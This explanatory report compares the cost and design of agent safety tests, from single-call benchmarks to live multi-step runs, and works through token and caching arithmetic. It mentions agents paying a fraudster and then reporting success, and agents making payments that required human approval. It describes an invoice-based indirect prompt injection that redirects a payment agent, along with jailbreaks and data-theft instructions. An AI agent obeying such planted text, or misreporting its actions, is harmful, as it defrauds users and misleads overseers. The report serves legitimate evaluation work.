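# What It Costs to Test the Safety of AI Agents: Single-Call Tests and Full Multi-Step Runs

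## The kinds of agent safety test, from one model call to a live environment

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as an email account or a payment system, so that it can carry out tasks for a user. Safety tests for agents measure how often an agent does something harmful, such as helping with a crime, leaking private data or paying the wrong person. In the cheapest tests, testers send the model one prepared text and read one reply. In the most expensive, they give the model working tools and let it act until it stops. The two differ greatly in price, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

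A *model call* is one request to a language model together with the response it returns. Providers charge for both by the *token*, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word or part of one. A model by itself only produces text, so developers build an agent by adding a *scaffold*, software that gives the model a list of tools, runs the tool it picks, and returns the result to it. The tools and the data behind them form the *environment*. A *step* is one round of this loop, consisting of a model call, the action the model chooses, and the result. A *trajectory* is the full record from the task to the last step. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper on safety monitors for agents, writes a trajectory as a sequence *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ in which each step *t*ᵢ pairs an action *a*ᵢ with an observation *o*ᵢ. A *judge* is a program or a second model that decides whether a response or a trajectory was unsafe.

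Suppose an office assistant built this way receives the message, "Please pay the invoice that came in this morning." It searches the inbox, opens the invoice and finds the amount due. Below the amount, a fraudster has added a line telling the assistant to first transfer $3,000 to another account. This is an *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in data that the agent will read. As Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*, the attack can work because language models receive both instructions and data as text, with no formal way to tell them apart. Their benchmark includes nearly the same case, in which a user wants a bill paid and an attacker wants as much money as possible sent to his account.

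Testers can turn the invoice into at least four different tests.

### A plain request

The simplest version removes the tools and the inbox. The tester asks the model for something it should refuse, such as an invoice with a hidden line that will trick a payment assistant. The model answers once, and a judge decides whether it refused or helped. That takes one model call, plus another if the judge is also a model. But this version tests a different threat, because the user is now the wrongdoer, whereas in the original story the user is honest and the attack comes in a document.

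StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden prompts that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, works this way. Testers often wrap such prompts in a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get past a model's training to refuse. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared several agent benchmarks, ran 50 of the prompts under each of three jailbreak templates, for a total of 150 calls per model.

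### A stored record

In a stored-record test, an agent has already handled the invoice, usually a different agent from the model being tested. The tester shows the model the full record, including the payment to the fraudster, and asks whether the agent behaved safely. The model gives its verdict in one call, and the judge only has to compare that verdict with a label that human annotators have agreed on.

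Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) built *R-Judge* from 569 such records, which average 2.6 turns and 206 words. Of these, 52.7% are unsafe. The model first reads each record and writes an analysis of the risks, then reads the record again with its own analysis and answers "safe" or "unsafe". GPT-4 grades the analyses of unsafe records against risk descriptions written by people.

The headline score for the verdicts is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many "unsafe" verdicts are right) and recall (how many unsafe records the model catches). Wang and colleagues found that F1 can favor a model that answers "unsafe" every time. Such a model has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share *π* of unsafe records, so its F1 is 2*π*/(1 + *π*). With *π* at 0.527, that gives 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models in their comparison, although all five could tell safe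 from unsafe records to some degree. An R-Judge F1 therefore means little without a second figure for how often the model correctly labels safe records as safe.

*ATBench*, by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), has longer records. Its 1,000 trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, average 9.01 turns and 3,950 tokens. To create each synthetic trajectory, a planner drafts a scenario, and simulators then write the tool calls, the tool results and the agent's replies. In some trajectories, a danger introduced early takes effect only several turns later. The model must give an overall verdict on each trajectory and, for the unsafe ones, identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed.

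A high score on ATBench or R-Judge shows that a model can recognize danger in another agent's conduct, but not that it would act safely itself. Li, Luo and colleagues state that ATBench tests models as evaluators and guards and does not measure how often deployed agents act unsafely. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, placing the model in a "verifier" role in R-Judge and in an acting role in tests where it chooses actions.

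Yuan and colleagues concluded that awareness of risk matters for safe execution because earlier work had found that agents cause fewer safety problems when a language model monitors them. That is a good reason to choose a monitor by its R-Judge score, but it is weaker evidence that the same model will act safely when it is doing a task itself, such as paying an invoice, and nobody has asked it whether anything looks wrong. There is some evidence of a gap between recognizing risk and acting safely. The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes SafePro, a benchmark of 275 professional tasks on which most models had unsafe rates of around 50% or higher. The models understood what was unsafe but failed to apply that knowledge when they acted.

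### A fixed prefix

In a fixed-prefix test, the model again acts as the agent, but only for one step. The tester writes the beginning of the run: the user's request, the call that opens the invoice, and the invoice text with the planted line. The model receives this as its own history and must choose the next action. If it calls the payment tool with the fraudster's account number, the attack has succeeded. A short program can check this, so the item may need only one model call.

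*InjecAgent*, by Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), is the best-known benchmark of this form. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 items. In one item, a user asks for a dentist's reviews, and one of the reviews is really an order to book an appointment. The test assumes the model has already made the right first tool call, and scoring starts with what the model does with the result.

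The number of calls depends on the attack. Thirty of the 62 attacker instructions call for direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a front door, and test items that use them end after one call. The other 32 call for stealing data, which takes two actions, fetching the data and then emailing it to the attacker. If the tested model takes the first action, GPT-4 makes up the tool's output and the tested model gets a second call. So 510 items need one call and 544 need one or two, which means the full set takes between 1,054 and 1,598 calls to the tested model.

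The main score leaves out invalid answers, such as those in the wrong format. When Wang and colleagues ran 300 of the items on 22 models, the share of valid answers ranged from 38.7% to 100%, so the attack success rate for some models is based on well under half of the items.

Debenedetti and colleagues raise a different objection, that InjecAgent gives the model the poisoned text directly and so never evaluates the model's planning. An agent that would not have opened the document gets no credit for avoiding it.

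Some tests fall between those that use a fixed prefix and those that use a stored record. In TS-Bench, as *StepGuard* (2026) describes it, the model receives the available tools, the history so far and a proposed tool call, and must classify whether carrying out that call would be unsafe. The input resembles InjecAgent's, but the model evaluates an action instead of choosing one.

### A live run

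For a live run, the tester prepares only the request, the tools, and an inbox containing the poisoned invoice. The rest depends on the model, which may open the invoice at once or look through old emails first. It may warn the user about the odd line, or pay the fraudster and then report that everything went well. Every step takes a model call, and the bill usually grows faster than the number of steps because each call includes the earlier text. The judge can look at the whole trajectory or just check whether money has reached the wrong account.

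The environments used in live runs vary widely in realism. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple one, in which the user is the wrongdoer. It has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, from fraud to harassment, expanded to 440 by varying the level of detail and whether the task includes a hint about which tool to call first. The 104 tools are stand-ins with no side effects. For example, a "dark web search" returns two invented addresses whenever the query contains the word "passport". Each task needs between two and eight different tools, usually in a particular order. In one logged run of a task to order a forged passport, the agent made four tool calls and then wrote a closing message, which took five model calls in all.

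AgentHarm scores agents mostly with hand-written checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address. An agent can earn partial credit. The benchmark uses a model only for narrow questions, such as whether an email is on topic. A separate judge checks every message in the run for refusals, because agents sometimes refuse only after using several tools.

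AgentDojo's tools read and change a shared state, so an early action can alter what the agent finds later. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four settings and paired every task with every goal in the same setting. This gave 629 pairs: 240 for an office workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel booking and 144 for banking. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it at over 900 pairs. User tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and attacker goals can take one to 20 steps.

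AgentDojo uses ordinary program code to check the state of the environment after each run. It does not use a model as judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. It reports how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack. The completion figures are needed because an agent too weak to carry out the attacker's task would otherwise look safe.

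OpenAgentSafety, by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, is even more realistic. Its agents use real tools inside containers, which are sealed-off compartments of a computer where software runs normally. According to Li, Fung and colleagues, its judge combines fixed rules with a language model to assess whether the run as a whole caused harm.

Researchers can also reuse material from one form of test in another. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAgentSafety trajectories as stored records for guard models to judge. Similarly, 414 of R-Judge's 569 records come from InjecAgent. It is therefore worth checking what the model had to do before relying on a benchmark's name.

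| Benchmark | Form of test | Items | Length of one item | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Plain request | 50 prompts under 3 templates, as Wang and colleagues ran it | 1 call | Refusal or harmful help |
| R-Judge | Stored record | 569 | 2.6 turns on average | Verdict and analysis against human annotation |
| ATBench | Stored record | 1,000 | 9.01 turns on average | Verdict and diagnosis against audited labels |
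| InjecAgent | Fixed prefix | 1,054 | 1 or 2 calls | Whether the model takes the attacker's action |
| AgentHarm | Live run, stand-in tools | 110 (440 with variants) | 2 to 8 different tools, with an average of 3.53 | Checklist for each task |
| AgentDojo | Live run, simulated applications | 629 in 2024, over 900 in 2026 | Up to 18 tool calls for the user's task | State of the environment |

The lengths in the table are measured in different units. Li, Luo and colleagues list R-Judge at 5.25 turns, but the R-Judge paper gives 2.6, probably because it counts a thought, an action and the feedback as a single turn. The number of different tools can also differ from the number of steps, since an agent can call the same tool repeatedly or several tools at once.

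### What "static" can mean

Papers often call the cheaper tests "static", a word with at least three meanings. It can mean that the model answers in one call. It can mean that the items form a fixed dataset, the same for every model and attacker. Or it can mean that the tester shows the model only one moment from a paused simulation, as in InjecAgent.

AgentDojo shows how the word "static" causes confusion. Debenedetti and colleagues say it is not static, because researchers can keep adding new tasks, attacks and defences. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also contrasts it with static benchmarks, but because its environment keeps a state and reacts. Li, Fung and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for tests on pre-recorded logs. AgentHarm is static only in that its tasks are a fixed dataset, and every task still requires a live run at full cost. A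 complaint that static tests miss something could therefore be about attackers who adapt or about later steps in a run. New attack texts help only with the first problem.

### How realistic the existing environments are

Li, Fung and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour published between April 2023 and March 2026. They classed 34 as sandboxed, meaning that the agent works with real or imitation tools in isolation. Four others run in containers, and in one, ToolEmu, a language model makes up the tools' responses. They classed only WASP as live, by which they mean that it uses real websites and services, whereas a live run can take place entirely in simulation. They left out R-Judge because they consider it a related resource rather than a test of behaviour.

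The survey acknowledges that its classification is imprecise in places. It counts InjecAgent as sandboxed, although no tool runs in that benchmark, and AgentDojo as containerised, although the AgentDojo paper describes Python objects that imitate applications. The figure of 34 therefore includes at least one fixed-prefix test, so not all 34 benchmarks involve live runs. Reclassifying a few benchmarks would not change the overall pattern, though. Only five of the 40 fall in the two most realistic classes, and 26 give the agent no more than a fixed, limited set of tools.

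## How the cost of a run grows with its number of steps

A live run of the invoice task costs more than a single call partly because it takes more calls, but in a long run most of the extra cost comes from the calls getting longer. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold has to resend the whole history with each call, and the provider charges for it every time. Anthropic describes this in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, where every request contains the standing instructions, all earlier messages and tool results, and the new message. By the payment assistant's fifth call, the scaffold has sent the tool descriptions five times and, if the assistant opened the invoice at step 2, the invoice three times.

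### The formula

Let *S* be the number of tokens in the starting text, which holds the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. Let *o* be the number of tokens the model writes at each step, and *d* the number each step adds to the history. *d* includes both the model's response and the tool's result, so the tester pays for each response once as output and again as input in every later call.

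The first call reads *S* tokens, the second reads *S* + *d*, the third reads *S* + 2*d*, and call number *T* reads *S* + (*T* − 1)*d*. Since 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*T* − 1) equals *T*(*T* − 1)/2, a run of *T* steps uses

input tokens = *T*·*S* + *d*·*T*(*T* − 1)/2

output tokens = *T*·*o*

Doubling the number of steps doubles the output and the *T*·*S* term, but roughly quadruples the term with *d*. In a short run, the starting text makes up most of the input. The history exceeds the starting text once *T* passes 1 + 2*S*/*d*, and beyond that point the total's growth gets closer to quadratic in *T*.

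### A worked example

The following example uses round numbers. The starting text has 3,000 tokens. Each step adds 800, of which the model writes 300 and the tool returns 500. A million tokens cost $5 as new input, $0.50 as cached input and $25 as output, which are the prices Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists for every Claude Opus model from 4.5 to 5. Other companies' prices can be close. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026), in *TraceBench*, used the same two input prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with output at $30.

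One call uses 3,000 input tokens ($0.015) and 300 output tokens ($0.0075), for a total of about $0.02. Without caching, a 10-step run uses 66,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens and costs $0.41. A 50-step run uses 1.13 million input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $6.03, about 15 times as much for five times as many steps. Only 42,200 of the 1.13 million input tokens are new text, and the model reads each new token 27 times on average.

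Because of the squared term, a budget based on the average length of a run will also be too low when run lengths vary. Suppose half the runs take 10 steps and half take 50. The average length is 30 steps, and a 30-step run costs $2.42 without caching, but the average cost per run is $3.22, a third more. A few very long runs can account for much of the bill, so a pilot should record the cost of each run, not only the mean number of steps.

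### Prompt caching

With prompt caching, the provider stores the computation for text it has already processed and reuses it when a later request begins with exactly the same text. As Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes, the provider writes the entire first request to the cache. On the second request, it reads that text back and writes only the model's last response and the next message. This suits agents well because each request normally begins with the entire previous request.

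In the example, the tester now pays the full input price the first time a token is sent and a tenth of that price each time it is sent again. A run has *S* + (*T* − 1)*d* new tokens, and the rest of its input is cached. The cost falls to $0.15 for the 10-step run and $1.13 for the 50-step run.

| Steps | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Multiple of one call, without and with caching |
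|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 300 | $0.02 | $0.02 | 1 and 1 |
| 10 | 66,000 | 3,000 | $0.41 | $0.15 | 18 and 7 |
| 30 | 438,000 | 9,000 | $2.42 | $0.56 | 107 and 25 |
| 50 | 1,130,000 | 15,000 | $6.03 | $1.13 | 268 and 50 |

Caching makes the squared term ten times smaller but does not remove it. In the example, a run of *T* steps costs 0.0205*T* + 0.002*T*² dollars without caching and 0.0099 + 0.0124*T* + 0.0002*T*² dollars with it. The squared term overtakes the linear one after about 10 steps without caching and after 62 with it, so for cached runs of 10 to 50 steps, cost stays fairly close to proportional to the number of steps.

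These figures leave out the surcharge that some providers add for writing to the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price for text it keeps for five minutes and twice the input price for text it keeps for an hour. The five-minute rate raises the 10-step run from $0.15 to $0.17 and the 50-step run from $1.13 to $1.18. The one-hour rate raises them to $0.20 and $1.34. The surcharge is small because the tester pays it only once per token. Caching is better left off for a single call whose text no later request will reuse, because it adds the surcharge and saves nothing.

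Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reports that caching cut the cost of a 10-turn conversation with long instructions by 53%. That is close to the 59% saved in the example's 10-step run with the five-minute surcharge included.

The discount can also be larger than in the example. According to Anthropic, cached input costs a twentieth of the normal input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. At those prices, and without the surcharge, the 50-step run costs 38 times as much as one call on Opus 5.5 and 32 times as much on Fable 5.1, compared with 50 times in the example. On Fable 5.1, output makes up just over half of the run's cost. Better caching alone could not bring the ratio below 26 at the example's other prices, because the model still has to write 50 responses and read 42,200 new tokens.

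A test can easily lose the caching discount by accident. The match must be exact, so if a scaffold puts the current time at the top of its instructions, nothing after the time matches. The provider then writes the whole history to the cache at every step and never reads it back. At the five-minute rate, the 50-step run would cost $7.44, more than with no caching. Changing the tool descriptions during a run also clears the cache.

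The five-minute lifetime restarts each time a request uses the stored text. It is measured from the start of the request, so time spent writing a long response counts too. If a slow tool delays step 30 past the five minutes, that step's input costs $0.13 instead of less than $0.02. Text must also be at least 512 tokens long to be cached on Claude Opus 5, and at least 4,096 on Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On those two older models, the first two requests in the example are too short to cache, which adds about three cents to the run.

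### When a single call is expensive

The cost of a single call depends on how much text the model has to read. A fixed-prefix test that begins at step 30 gives the model the starting text and 29 steps of history, or 26,200 tokens. At the example's prices, the call costs about $0.14, six times as much as a call on the starting text alone. That is a quarter of the cost of the entire cached 30-step run ($0.56) and about a seventeenth of the cost of the uncached run.

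The saving from a fixed prefix depends on what the tester would otherwise have paid and how often they reuse the prefix. A tester who wants 20 responses to one prefix can cache it, after which each further call costs about $0.02. The tester must wait for the first response to start before sending the other requests, because Anthropic makes the cache entry available only then. If the tester sends all 20 requests at once, they pay for the full prefix each time.

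Stored-record tests also cost more when the run has more steps. The average ATBench record has 3,950 tokens and costs about $0.02 to read, but a record of the example's 50-step run would have 43,000 tokens and cost about $0.22, including a short verdict. Having a model judge the whole trajectory of a live run adds the same amount to the cost of the run. A program that checks the final state of the environment, as AgentDojo's does, adds no model calls.

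### Token counts from real runs

*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) measured token use on a live test that resembles the invoice task. The agents do construction-finance work with simulated accounting, email and banking software. If a task involves a payment, the agent must prepare it and leave it for a person to approve. An agent that makes the payment itself fails, even if the payment is correct.

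Srivastava ran 40 tasks five times each with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The 200 runs used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens. Input made up about 97% of the total, which Srivastava attributes to the growing history that the scaffold sends at each step.

That is 49,500 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens per run, compared with 46,400 and 2,400 for an 8-step run in the worked example. Srivastava also priced the same volume at the uncached rates for Claude Opus 4.8, the same rates the example uses, and got $0.285 a run. The example's 8-step run costs $0.29. The example is thus realistic in size for short runs, but these totals cannot confirm that growth is quadratic in the number of steps, because they pool runs of different lengths.

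Longer and heavier runs can use far more tokens than the example. Bendinelli and colleagues gave agents recordings from simulated physical systems and asked them to work out which property of the system had changed. This tests ability rather than safety, but the loop is the same. In one condition, GPT-5.5 used about 0.97 million tokens per run, although it started Python only about 14 times. A 14-step run in the example reads 115,000 tokens. Even allowing for other tool calls, each step must have added far more than the example's 800 tokens.

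Caching lowered the cost of runs in the same experiment. At the full input price, 0.97 million tokens would cost at least $4.85. The average GPT-5.5 run cost between $1.30 and $1.80 in every main condition, so the provider must have billed most of the tokens at the cached rate.

### What bends the curve

The formula assumes that every step adds the same amount and that the history is never cut. Real runs break both assumptions.

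**Long tool outputs.** The cost of a tool result depends on when it arrives, because every later call includes it. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF at about 125,000. If the agent opens the paper at step 1 of a 50-step run, the scaffold sends it 49 times. At the example's prices, that adds $30.63 without caching and $3.63 with it. If the agent opens it at step 49, it adds about $0.63. In *TraceBench*, printed program output made up 77–80% of GPT-5.5's input and roughly 29–55% of the other agents' input, counting the output each time the model reread it.

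Agents that operate a computer through its screen receive screenshots as tool results, which Anthropic bills as input. The descriptions of Anthropic's standard computer-use tools also add about 4,500 tokens to each request, and those of its browser tools add about 6,600. Either set would more than double *S* in the example.

Many scaffolds replace old steps with a short summary when the history gets long. If a scaffold does this every fixed number of steps, the history stays bounded and the cost becomes roughly proportional to the number of steps, *T*. Suppose the agent in the example writes a 1,000-token summary after every 10 steps. Including the four extra calls that write the summaries, the cost of the 50-step run falls from $6.03 to $2.56 without caching. With caching, it falls only from $1.13 to about $0.89, because caching had already made the removed text cheap.

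Dropping old steps from the history can make a run more expensive. Suppose a scaffold keeps only the starting text and the nine latest steps. From step 11 on, it drops one old step before every call, so the text after the starting text no longer matches the cache and the provider processes it at full price. The 50-step run then costs about $1.95, whereas keeping the entire history would cost $1.13. Claude Code limits this problem with images by removing the oldest ones in batches, which Anthropic says causes reprocessing once per batch instead of at every new screenshot.

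**Reasoning tokens.** Some models write out their reasoning before they respond, and testers pay for it at the output price. If the model writes 1,500 reasoning tokens per step and the scaffold discards them, one call in the example costs $0.06 and the cached 50-step run costs $3.00. Both cost almost three times as much as they would without reasoning, and the ratio between them stays at 50. If the reasoning stays in the history, as it does by default on recent Claude models, *d* also grows, and the 50-step run costs $4.25, or 71 times as much as one call.

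**Retries.** A failed call late in a run is expensive to repeat because the scaffold must send the whole history again. Restarting the whole run costs even more. If the environment crashes after step 40 of the example and the tester has to start over, the lost steps have already cost $0.83 with caching, almost three quarters of the cost of a complete 50-step run. Bendinelli and colleagues restarted runs that ended because of infrastructure failures, which keeps those failures from affecting the scores but adds the cost of the lost steps to the total.

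**Early refusal.** When the task itself is harmful, as in AgentHarm, a model that refuses immediately ends the run after one call, while one that complies goes on to use the tools. Suppose one model refuses 90% of a set of 10-step tasks at the first call, another refuses 10%, and all other runs complete all 10 steps. With caching, the average run costs under $0.04 for the first model and $0.14 for the second. The safer model is about four times cheaper to test, so a budget based on it would be much too small for the other.

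This does not hold for prompt injection, where the user's request is legitimate and a safe agent ignores the hidden instruction and finishes the task. That may take as many steps as following the hidden instruction. A low cost is also not evidence of safety, because models that cannot do the task cost little to run too. Two of the models that Srivastava tried could not produce usable tool calls and used only about 2,000 tokens per run. Even the three models with valid scores ranged from 13,000 to 51,000 tokens per run on the same tasks.

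### Waiting time

The number of steps affects price and waiting time differently. The calls in a single-call test do not depend on one another, so a tester can send as many at once as the provider's rate limits allow. In a live run, the agent cannot choose its next action until the environment has returned the result of the last one. If the model and the tool together take six seconds per step, a 50-step run takes five minutes, however much computing power the tester buys. Separate runs can happen in parallel, so a hundred of them also take about five minutes if the rate limits allow it and the machines that host the environments can handle the load.

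Caching lowers the price and shortens the wait. In Anthropic's early figures for a 10-turn conversation, it cut the time to the first token of a response from about 10 seconds to about 2.5.

Tests that don't need immediate results may qualify for a batch discount, where the tester submits many requests together and the provider processes them when it has capacity. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output tokens and names large-scale evaluations as one of the intended uses. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a batch can hold up to 100,000 requests, and most batches finish within an hour, but a batch expires if it isn't finished within 24 hours. Terms vary between providers and change often, so testers should check the current ones before relying on them.

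All 1,054 first calls of InjecAgent would fit into one batch. At the half-price batch rate, one call in the worked example costs about $0.01. A cached run of 10 steps costs 14 times as much, and one of 50 steps costs 100 times as much. Both ratios are double those in the table.

A tester could also batch live runs by submitting step 1 of every run as one batch, then step 2, and so on. At an hour per batch, 50 steps would take about two days. The five-minute cache would usually expire between steps, and without it a batched run costs $3.01, half the uncached price but still more than the $1.13 for a cached run at normal speed. Anthropic combines the batch and cache discounts when both apply, but the long gaps between steps make that hard here. Its hosted service for running agents, Claude Managed Agents, has no batch mode because the sessions are interactive. It also charges $0.08 per hour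 while an agent is running, which adds less than a cent to a five-minute run.

Testers who run an open model on their own hardware pay for processor time instead of tokens, so they also pay for any time the processors sit idle while a tool responds. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, where they searched for unsafe trajectories by exploring many possible continuations of the same run. They kept the processors busy by generating and judging many continuations together, and they reused earlier verdicts where paths overlapped. They still allowed 600 seconds for each of their 72 prompts, or up to 12 hours per model if the prompts run one after another.

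## What whole evaluations have cost, and who can pay

The figures so far are for one run of one task. Published costs cover hundreds or thousands of runs, and an "evaluation" can be anything from one model on one benchmark to a study of many models. One of the most detailed accounts is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from the Princeton-based project of the same name (HAL), which runs agents on existing benchmarks and records their costs. The team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 live runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 a run. The benchmarks measure ability in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, not safety. But the agents go through the same loop of model calls and tool results as agents in a live safety test, so the total is a fair guide to what many-step safety tests can cost.

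*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the costs for seven of the nine benchmarks. Each figure below is for one pass, in which one agent (a model with a particular scaffold) attempts every task once.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost of a pass | Highest cost of a pass | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |
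| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes reported software faults | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |

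Running one agent through all seven costs $790 if each pass costs the median and $7,630 if each costs the maximum. Even the maximums can be too low for planning, because the table includes only passes that someone was willing to pay for. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected that pass to cost about $20,000.

Ndzomga puts the cost of the whole HAL leaderboard at about $46,000 for 242 passes. The Hugging Face community article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which promotes the EvalEval Coalition's format for sharing test results, presents this as an independent reproduction of HAL's figure. But Ndzomga, a co-author of the HAL paper, took the costs from HAL's own leaderboard after the project had added more runs. The two totals agree because they largely count the same spending.

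Newer models have not made a pass cheap. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives prices collected in June 2026 from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that runs different models in the same scaffold, OpenHands. The paper lists the Claude model only as "Claude 5".

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 54 | $64 | $300 | $674 |
| GAIA | 165 | $297 | $122 | $1,305 |
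| SWT-bench | 500 | $810 | $460 | $735 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $935 | $760 | $715 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified and the cheapest on Commit0. A tester therefore cannot tell from one benchmark which model will cost the most on another, and needs to run a small pilot on each benchmark.

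### Suites of single calls

A single call is cheap, but some test suites contain hundreds of thousands of them. HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, compares language models on 42 kinds of task. According to Hugging Face, its API fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model. The highest fee covered about 591,000 queries to J1-Jumbo, an AI21 model, at 1.8 cents each. The lowest was for OpenAI's code-cushman-001, which received only about 60,000 queries, so the two fees are not directly comparable. Among models with a query count similar to J1-Jumbo's, the lowest fee was $168.

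*MedHELM* (2025), a medical suite in the same style with 35 benchmarks, cost between $805 and $1,806 per model. These figures are upper limits that assume every answer runs to its maximum length, and they include fees for the models that grade the answers. Even the lowest is more than the $790 cost of running a typical agent on seven HAL benchmarks, so the number of items can affect the total cost as much as the number of steps in each.

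Calls have also become much cheaper since HELM. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how models make high-stakes decisions, made 16,564 calls to eight models for $5.35, or about 0.03 cents a call. The calls averaged about 570 tokens and cost less than a fiftieth as much as J1-Jumbo's queries in HELM, which averaged about 550 tokens. Some of the gap is because J1-Jumbo was the most expensive model in HELM, while the newer study used small or inexpensive models such as Mistral-7B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

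### What agent safety tests have cost

Published costs for two of the best-known agent safety benchmarks are far lower than HAL's. Andriushchenko and colleagues estimate that one pass through AgentHarm's 264 public tasks costs $1 to $4 with GPT-4o, at September 2024 prices, and no more than $0.25 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The pass takes about 10 minutes. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that AgentDojo's 629 attack cases cost about $35 with GPT-4o, plus $4 for the 97 user tasks without an attack.

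Testing defences multiplies the cost, since each defence needs its own set of live runs. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tests whether planted instructions can make a banking agent reveal what it has seen. Running 192 scenarios with GPT-4o cost about $8, and testing four defences on the same scenarios cost about $32.

These tests are cheap mainly because their runs are short. A pass through AgentHarm uses 0.5 to 1.5 million tokens, or 1,900 to 5,700 per task. HAL's runs used more than 2.5 billion tokens in total, or about 115,000 each. That is at least 20 times as many as AgentHarm uses per task, and about as many as the model reads in the worked example's 14-step run.

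Tests of dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes, tend to involve longer tasks. *SecProbe* (2026) sets coding agents 353 tasks on software vulnerabilities and budgets about $5,000 to run nine models once in each of two scaffolds. Two other recent ability tests also give an idea of current prices. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different needs, and *Video2World* (2026) has coding agents build interactive simulations from video.

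| Test | What the stated cost covers | Stated cost | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | GPT-4o on 264 tasks | $1–$4 | 0.4–1.5 cents |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o on 629 attack cases | $35 | 5.6 cents |
| *SecProbe* | 9 models, 2 scaffolds, 353 tasks | $5,000 | $0.79 |
| *PersonaCUABench* | 8 models, about 2,960 runs | $4,737 | $1.60 |
| HAL | 9 models, 9 benchmarks, 21,730 runs | $40,000 | $1.84 |
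| *Video2World* | 9 agents, 222 tasks | $9,700 | $4.85 |

Some of the totals are estimates rather than actual spending. The *SecProbe* figure includes a reserve for unexpected costs, and the *Video2World* figure multiplies average costs by the full number of tasks. *PersonaCUABench* prices every token at the full list price, although 68% of the input was cached. If cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, the input cost would be about 61% lower. The *PersonaCUABench* total also includes only the latest scored run for each combination of model and task, so it excludes the cost of any earlier attempts.

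### Why similar tests cost such different amounts

When two models run the same tasks with the same scaffold, token prices can account for nearly all of the difference in cost. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025)* lists a cost of $412.42 for CORE-Bench Hard with the CORE-Agent scaffold. Its page for *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, lists $4.21 for the same combination. Opus 4.1 cost 98 times as much, and its token prices are 100 times as high for input and 125 times as high for output.

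Models with similar token prices can cost very different amounts to run, because one may take more steps or read more text. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can find vulnerabilities in phone apps. On one home-automation app, an attempt cost $65.80 on average with GPT-5.5 in the OpenCode scaffold and $7.68 with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, although both models have a list price of $5 per million input tokens. On an audiobook app, the two agents' costs differed by only about a factor of two.

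That comparison changes both the model and the scaffold, as do many published examples of scaffold costs. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the effect of scaffolds with two agents on Online Mind2Web, one costing $171 and the other $1,577. But the first used GPT-5 and the second used Claude Sonnet 4, so the ninefold difference is not due to the scaffold alone.

The same caution applies to a larger figure from Exgentic, a project that tests general-purpose agents across several environments. Hugging Face reports that Exgentic spent $22,000 and found that costs on identical tasks varied by a factor of 33, and it attributes this variation to the choice of scaffold. But *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes the study as comparing five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. If the factor of 33 covers every combination, some of the variation must come from model prices.

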